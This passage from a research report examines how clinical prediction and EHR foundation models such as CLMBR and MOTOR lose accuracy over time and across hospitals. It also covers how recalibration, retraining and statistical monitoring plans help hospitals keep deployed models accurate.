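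Results from a related model roughly separate the two effects. In *MOTOR*, Steinberg, Fries, Shah and colleagues (2023) introduced a foundation model that learns to predict the time until a patient receives each of thousands of codes. They tested it on six diagnoses, first in patients from the main dataset and then in patients from the most recent nine months of records. They measured performance with the C statistic, which resembles the AUROC but accounts for when events happen.

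| Average over six diagnoses | Main test | Most recent nine months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best conventional model for each diagnosis | 0.807 | 0.762 | −0.045 |
| Best version of MOTOR | 0.859 | 0.838 | −0.021 |

MOTOR led by 0.052 in the main test and by 0.076 on the recent patients. About two-thirds of its later lead came from higher accuracy at the start, and the rest from a smaller decline. The decline also varied by diagnosis, with both kinds of model losing 0.055 on fatty liver disease but improving slightly on lupus. A nine-month sample can't show how the models would perform after five or ten years.

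### Size and recency

Guo and colleagues also concluded that pretraining on more patients makes CLMBR more robust. They pretrained two network designs on sets of 36,000 to 1.8 million patients. Transformers, the type of network used in modern language models, gained more from additional data than gated recurrent units, which read a sequence one step at a time and update a running summary. The recurrent networks generally did better with small pretraining sets.

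But the larger sets also contained newer records. The smallest covered 2009–2012 and the largest 2009–2019, while the later test patients came from 2020 and 2021. A network pretrained on records up to 2019 learned from recent drugs, codes and tests that were missing from the records up to 2012. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this could explain some of the improvement, so it is unclear how much robustness comes from size. The newer records do not undermine their comparison of the two designs, since both learned from the same sets.

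The recency of training data can matter even without pretraining. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers trained ordinary models on single years of Hong Kong data and tested them on patients from 2018. For predicting death, the AUROC was 0.852 with training data from 2008 and 0.878 with data from 2017. Data from 2013 gave the highest AUROC, 0.881, so newer data was not always better.

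To isolate the effect of the number of patients, researchers would need to pretrain networks on different numbers of similar patients from the same years, then test each network on later years. Two of the Stanford sets covered the same years, 2009–2012, but the smaller one included only patients who had been admitted to hospital, so the sets differed in type of patient as well as number. The task models in this experiment learned from admissions up to 2019, so the later test covered a gap of only one or two years and can't show whether a network pretrained on more patients would last a decade.

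There is better evidence that pretraining on more data improves accuracy in general than that it makes models last longer. When Steinberg and colleagues pretrained MOTOR on samples of 5%, 10% and 25% of the data, its performance fell quickly as the sample shrank. They did not report whether the versions pretrained on less data also deteriorated faster over time.

### Other hospitals and missing codes

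A later version of CLMBR, pretrained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients, predicts the next code instead of the next day's codes. In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (2024), Guo, Fries and colleagues tested it on children at Toronto's SickKids hospital and adults in MIMIC-IV. They compared its predictions of eight outcomes with those of gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

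| Model | Mean AUROC, SickKids | Mean AUROC, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting trained on local patients | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| CLMBR as released | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| CLMBR after further pretraining on local patients | 0.901 | 0.848 |

Only the models with further pretraining were significantly better than gradient boosting. They needed 128 labelled examples per outcome to match gradient boosting trained on all the local data. But gradient boosting had the highest AUROC for long stays at both hospitals. The researchers divided patients into training and test sets regardless of date, so the study shows that CLMBR can move between hospitals but doesn't show whether it stays accurate over time.

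CLMBR lost data when it was moved to other hospitals because its vocabulary is fixed and the software drops any code outside it. It processed 50.9% fewer events at SickKids, and 30.9% fewer in MIMIC-IV, than networks pretrained at each hospital. In *Clin-JEPA*, Yang, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that the vocabulary covered 83.1% of laboratory events in MIMIC-IV but only 12.6% of vital-sign events and 4.8% of medication events in intensive care. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) left CLMBR out of its asthma tests because the data used a different coding system for diagnoses.

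The same problem could arise over time within one hospital. If a laboratory adopts a new code after pretraining, the frozen network can't process it, and retraining the logistic regression on top would not help because the network's output contains no information from that code. The hospital would have to map the new code to an old one or extend the vocabulary and train the network again. A count-based model also leaves out new codes at first, but ordinary retraining can add them.

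### Newer comparisons

Newer models avoid a fixed vocabulary by reading records as text. Yang and colleagues built theirs on a general-purpose language model and tested it on 34 intensive-care tasks in three groups. With only the patient's history as input, its mean AUROC was 0.838, 0.817 and 0.868 in the groups, compared with 0.793, 0.753 and 0.838 for CLMBR. CLMBR was at a disadvantage because, unlike the new model, it had not been pretrained on MIMIC-IV.

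In *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) found no such gap on Stanford patients. A general language model and CLMBR both averaged an AUROC of 0.769 across groups of tasks. On the UK Biobank, a large British health database, only 16% of the medical codes matched CLMBR's vocabulary, and the language model did better, at 0.751 against 0.736. When the researchers limited the language model to the codes CLMBR could read, its score fell to 0.743, so missing codes explain roughly half of its lead. The language model took almost 22 hours to process the Stanford records, while CLMBR took six minutes.

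Models that use counts of codes also remain competitive. In the same Stanford tests, gradient boosting on detailed counts scored 0.777, slightly above both pretrained models. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (2025) reports higher scores for counts than for CLMBR in predicting long stays, intensive-care transfers, readmission and pancreatic cancer, with either of two classifiers. CLMBR's higher accuracy in the 2023 study may therefore not hold against a stronger count-based model, although that study's team got similar results with gradient boosting and logistic regression.

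None of these comparisons measures ageing, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2023 test by following an EHR foundation model's accuracy year by year. Slides by Fries (2025), a co-author of the 2023 study, still cited that study as the evidence for robustness over time. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, came closer by pretraining on SickKids records up to May 2023 and testing on later admissions. But they were comparing ways of turning records into network inputs and did not track how accuracy changed as the models aged. Xiong and colleagues measured decay over several years, but their method, ADAPT, is not a foundation model.

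## How well do recalibration, retraining and monitoring keep a deployed model accurate?

No training method or input that the team tested kept models accurate over time for every outcome, so a hospital that keeps using a model will probably have to update it. The team's 2021 systematic review examined other researchers' work on updating models. Guo and colleagues screened 4,457 records published up to January 2021 and included 15 studies. Thirteen of the 15 used logistic regression, and only two made their code public.

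### What the 15 studies found

All 11 studies that measured calibration found that predicted risks had drifted from observed rates. Only three of the 12 that measured discrimination found that ranking had worsened. These proportions don't show how often deployed models fail, because the review included only studies that tried a remedy, and researchers are more likely to try one where something has gone wrong. The studies also had no agreed threshold for deterioration.

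The three studies that found models becoming worse at ranking patients all used data from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that supplied the data for MIMIC-IV. Nestor and colleagues wrote two of them, both about a change of record system. The other nine studies pooled data from several centres, which may hide a sudden change at one hospital. It is therefore unclear from the review whether Beth Israel was unusual. The team's later work at Stanford suggests that it wasn't, because the count-based model became worse at ranking patients there too.

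The studies tried several remedies, often more than one each.

| Remedy | Studies | What analysts do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 12 | Estimate the weights again on newer data | Improved calibration, often no more than recalibration did; protected ranking after a change of record system |
| Recalibration | 7 | Adjust the predicted risks | Improved calibration, but often not ranking |
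| Incremental updating | 6 | Adjust the existing weights as new data arrive | Improved calibration, but no more than recalibration did |
| Choosing by statistical test | 6 | Compare several remedies and pick one | The choice varied with the severity of the decay and the amount of new data |
| Grouping features by clinical concept | 2 | Combine columns that measure the same thing | Reduced the loss of ranking |

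### Why recalibration corrects risks but not rankings

Recalibration usually means fitting a small logistic regression whose only input is the old model's prediction. It works on the log-odds, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the old predicted risk and $p'$ the new one:

$$\text{logit}(p') = a + b\,\text{logit}(p)$$

Analysts estimate $a$ and $b$ from recent patients whose outcomes they know. The intercept $a$ moves all the risks up or down, and the slope $b$ spreads them out or pulls them together.

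For example, $a = -0.81$ and $b = 1$ would suit a model trained during an influenza epidemic, when 20% of patients had the disease, and used after the share had fallen to 10%. The odds of influenza fell from 1/4 to 1/9, so the new odds are 4/9 of the old ones, and $\ln(4/9)$ is −0.81. Adding −0.81 to the log-odds multiplies every patient's odds by 4/9. A predicted risk of 40% corresponds to odds of 0.667, which become 0.296, or a risk of about 23%. A predicted risk of 5% becomes about 2%.

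The first patient still ranks above the second. When $b$ is positive, a higher $p$ always gives a higher $p'$, so every pair of patients keeps its order. The AUROC depends only on that order, so it cannot change.

Recalibration therefore also can't correct a wrong order. Suppose two patients each have a predicted risk of 40%, one because the record contains a lactate test, which is now routine, and the other because of dangerously low blood pressure. Their true risks are now 10% and 40%. Any choice of $a$ and $b$ gives both patients the same new risk. A new risk of 25% would match their average but be wrong for each patient. The model needs a new weight for the lactate test. Two of the seven recalibration studies partly addressed this by adding some individual features to the formula, which can change the order.

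### Retraining and changes of record system

Retraining can correct the ranking because it re-estimates every weight. Nestor and colleagues found that after Beth Israel changed its record system in 2008, the AUROC of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) fell by 0.29 for predicting death and by 0.10 for predicting length of stay. Retraining on the previous year's data protected against this kind of loss. But after a hospital switches record systems, it must treat enough patients and learn their outcomes before it can retrain on the new system's data.

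Grouping features can help from the first day. Clinical experts grouped raw columns that measured the same thing, so heart rates from the old and new systems fed into the same input. With grouped features, the AUROC fell by only 0.06 for predicting death and 0.03 for predicting length of stay. Two automatic alternatives did not reduce the loss. One matched codes through a standard medical vocabulary, and the other compressed the columns into a smaller number of combinations. A hospital that wants this protection therefore needs experts' time.

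### Choosing an update

Retraining takes more data and work than recalibration, and may not be worth it. Davis and colleagues developed a procedure for choosing how to update a model, which Guo and colleagues describe in the review. It uses data from recent patients to compare no update, several forms of recalibration, and full retraining, then selects the simplest option whose performance is statistically indistinguishable from that of more complex ones. It selected more complex updates when calibration had worsened more, when the model itself was more complex, and when more new data were available. The amount of data probably matters because retraining needs many patients to work well and the statistical test needs many to detect a small advantage.

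Guo and colleagues concluded that the best remedy depends on the type and severity of the shift, and that there is no standard way to match remedies to shifts. They did not recommend a particular remedy or an update schedule, but they asked researchers to use common definitions, compare established remedies on more datasets and measure how shift affects clinical decisions. The team's 2022 experiment on intensive care was one such comparison of remedies.

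The results suggest a rough order in which hospitals could try repairs, although the team does not state one. If the model still ranks patients well by risk and only its predicted probabilities are off, recalibration should be enough, and it needs relatively few patients because it estimates only two numbers. If the ranking has worsened, as it did for sepsis in Boston, the hospital has to retrain. Lemmon and colleagues' results suggest that it could retrain with a small fraction of the original features. Pretraining might let it retrain less often, but the team did not test different schedules.

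### How much history to use

A hospital that retrains must also decide how far back its data should go. Recent patients resemble future ones more closely, but a longer history contains more patients. Zhou and colleagues compared models trained on all past data with models trained only on recent data, which covered the last four months for Covid-19 and the last four years for everything else. They also trained models on a random sample of the full history, the same size as the recent set, to separate the effect of having more patients from the effect of using older ones.

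| Data | Which training data worked better |
|---|---|
| Covid-19 deaths, national | Recent data, however old the model |
| Covid-19 deaths, Pennsylvania | All history |
| MIMIC-IV, liver transplant candidates, chest X-rays | About equal or slightly better with recent data at first, then all history |
| Breast and lung cancer survival | About equal at first, then all history once models were 8 to 22 years old |
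| Colon cancer survival | Little difference |

In MIMIC-IV, the Pennsylvania data, the transplant data and the X-rays, training on a long history seems to have helped because it included more patients. The advantage disappeared when the researchers cut the history to the size of the recent set. The national Covid-19 data already had over 940,000 patients and few features, so adding patients could do little to improve a simple model. In the cancer data, models trained on all history performed better when registries dropped a coding scheme, probably because their training data also included patients without those codes.

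Differences in training data help explain why the MIMIC-IV result appears to conflict with the team's finding that a 2017–2019 model often beat a 2008–2016 model on patients from 2017–2019. The 2008–2016 model had no data from the later years, whereas both of Zhou and colleagues' options included the newest data available. Zhou and colleagues also predicted only death in intensive care, an outcome for which the team found less decay than for sepsis or long stays. Older records could be less useful for predicting sepsis and long stays, but neither study tested this.

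### When predictions change outcomes

Retraining and recalibration assume that recent outcomes show what would have happened to patients without the model. This stops being true once doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of death without treatment, doctors treat everyone above 30%, and the treatment halves the risk. Twenty patients die instead of 40. An analyst who compares the predictions with the deaths will conclude that the model predicts twice the true risk. If the analyst recalibrates it, the model will give similar patients a 20% risk, doctors will no longer treat them, and 40 of the next 100 will die.

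A model's errors can also affect the recorded outcomes used to retrain it. If a false alarm for sepsis leads a doctor to record sepsis, the next model will learn that such patients have it. Adam and colleagues simulated such feedback loops in one of the 15 studies. Guo and colleagues report that retraining on all available data protected against them better than retraining on recent data alone, presumably because the older records predate the model's use. This is a reason to keep older data even where recent data alone would otherwise work better.

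*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) approaches the problem through causal inference, which aims to estimate what would have happened under a different treatment. At a minimum, a hospital would need to record whether each patient's doctor saw an alert and what the doctor did in response.

Some models also determine which patients' outcomes become known. *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* (Tsering, 2025) describes a model that flags primary-care patients who may have undiagnosed narrowing of the arteries, so that specialists can examine them. Specialists can confirm or reject the diagnosis in these patients, but those the model misses may never be tested, so the hospital can count false alarms more easily than missed cases.

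### A monitoring plan

To choose between recalibration and retraining, a hospital has to notice that something has changed and find out what. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe the framework that Stanford Health Care uses. Shah is a co-author, and the team revised the paper in January 2026. The framework has three parts:

- **System integrity** covers whether the software is running, whether it produces errors and whether changes in surrounding computer systems have affected it.
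- **Performance** covers whether the model stays accurate as medical practice and its input data change.
- **Impact** covers whether the model still benefits clinicians and patients.

For each part, the hospital specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do. The framework covers generative AI as well as prediction models. Stanford's chief medical information officer, Christopher Sharp, described the same three parts at a January 2026 webinar, as reported in Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026).

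The invented hospital could use a plan like the one below for its model that predicts death before discharge. The entries are hypothetical and do not come from Stanford.

| Part | Measure | Review | Who acts | Planned action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Share of patients with a score; share with no laboratory results | Daily | IT engineer | Hide the scores until the data link works again |
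| Performance | AUROC; predicted and actual deaths | Every three months | Data scientist | Recalibrate if only the risks are off; retrain if the ranking has worsened |
| Impact | Share of alerts that change a patient's care | Every six months | Senior doctor | Change the alert or retire the model |

Deciding on the actions in advance matters because the people who review a model may otherwise disagree about whether a decline is bad enough to act on. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is costly for hospitals with few resources, and that departments in the same hospital can define success in conflicting ways.

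### Telling decay from chance

Decay is hard to detect with few patients. If the invented hospital admits 100 patients a month and 7% die, monthly deaths will usually vary by chance between 2 and 12. A model that overestimates risk by half would predict 10 or 11 deaths a month, which is within that range. Over a year, with 1,200 patients, about 84 would be expected to die, but the model would predict 126 deaths. That gap is far too large to be chance, but doctors would have used the wrong risks for a year before it was clear.

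Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should use formal tests with known error rates instead of occasional manual checks. They separate the question of whether the data have changed from the question of whether the model has become worse. For the second question, let $M_0$ be the model's performance before deployment, $M_1$ its performance now, and $\tau$ the largest drop that clinicians would accept. The test compares

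$$H_0: M_0 - M_1 \leq \tau \qquad \text{with} \qquad H_1: M_0 - M_1 > \tau$$

and raises an alarm only if the data are hard to reconcile with $H_0$. With an original AUROC of 0.80 and a $\tau$ of 0.03, for example, a new AUROC of 0.76 would trigger an alarm only if the sample were large enough to make a true value of 0.77 or more unlikely.

In a position paper, Dolin and colleagues propose that analysts test a model's performance when they detect a change in the data. If performance has dropped, the analysts look for the patients most affected, collect outcomes for them and recalibrate the model. A hospital that tests 20 features every month at the usual 5% level would average one false alarm a month even if nothing had changed, so Dolin and colleagues favour methods that control errors across many tests. They list the shortage of recorded outcomes as an unsolved problem.

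### Early warning without outcomes

Since patients' features arrive before their outcomes, a change in the features could give an earlier warning. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 239,246 hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV. They summarized each year's patients as a probability distribution, measured the difference between each pair of years, and drew a map with similar years close together. Separately, they trained models on each year's data to predict death in hospital and tested them on every other year.

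The map showed two groups of years, before and after American hospitals switched from one international system of disease codes, ICD-9, to its successor, ICD-10, in 2015. The models' performance split the years in nearly the same way, with models doing best on patients from their own side of the switch. The two groupings matched to a statistically significant degree in 23 of 24 tests. The switch mattered even though the researchers had combined the codes into broad chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, because some kinds of diagnosis and procedure had moved from one chapter to another. Grouping codes therefore does not guarantee stability, and the expert groupings that worked for Nestor and colleagues may have done so because they were more specific.

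This is weaker evidence for an early warning than the title suggests. The researchers compared all the years at once, after the event, and didn't test whether the method would have raised an alarm in time. The match also depends on a single large change that every hospital knew about in advance. The dates in MIMIC-IV are approximate, but the main conclusions held when the researchers used the original three-year blocks.

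Monitoring only the features will also miss pure concept shift, such as that caused by a better treatment for pneumonia, because it shows up only in the outcomes. In other cases, the features change but the model stays accurate. Feature checks are therefore most useful for quickly catching broken data links and new codes, and the hospital still needs outcomes to judge the model.

### Who is responsible for monitoring?

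Many hospitals have not assigned this work to anyone. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts, including clinicians, computer scientists and specialists in law and ethics. Nearly all knew that models deteriorate, and most could describe a specific failure, but people had usually discovered these failures by chance. At one institution, a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. A senior informatics doctor at a major academic centre recalled that the centre had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and had begun by checking each model once a year.

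Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic institutions. They recruited interviewees partly through personal contacts, so the sample can't show how common such plans are, and Stanford's framework is at least one exception. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. According to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), most AI systems deployed in radiology lack robust performance monitoring.

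*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* reviewed 19 governance frameworks, and 16 of them called for maintenance and monitoring, so a shortage of advice does not explain the gap. Owens and colleagues point to incentives instead. Hospitals gain more recognition for adopting new tools than for maintaining old ones. They are also not always liable for harms they never knew about, so a hospital that looks for failures may take on extra legal risk.

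Most health systems also lack the staff or funds for comprehensive monitoring, according to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American nonprofit, though it reports that some organizations make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. Outside pressure may give hospitals more reason to monitor their models. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has introduced a certification for responsible use of AI that, according to *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, covers a hospital's ability to monitor the safety and effectiveness of its systems.
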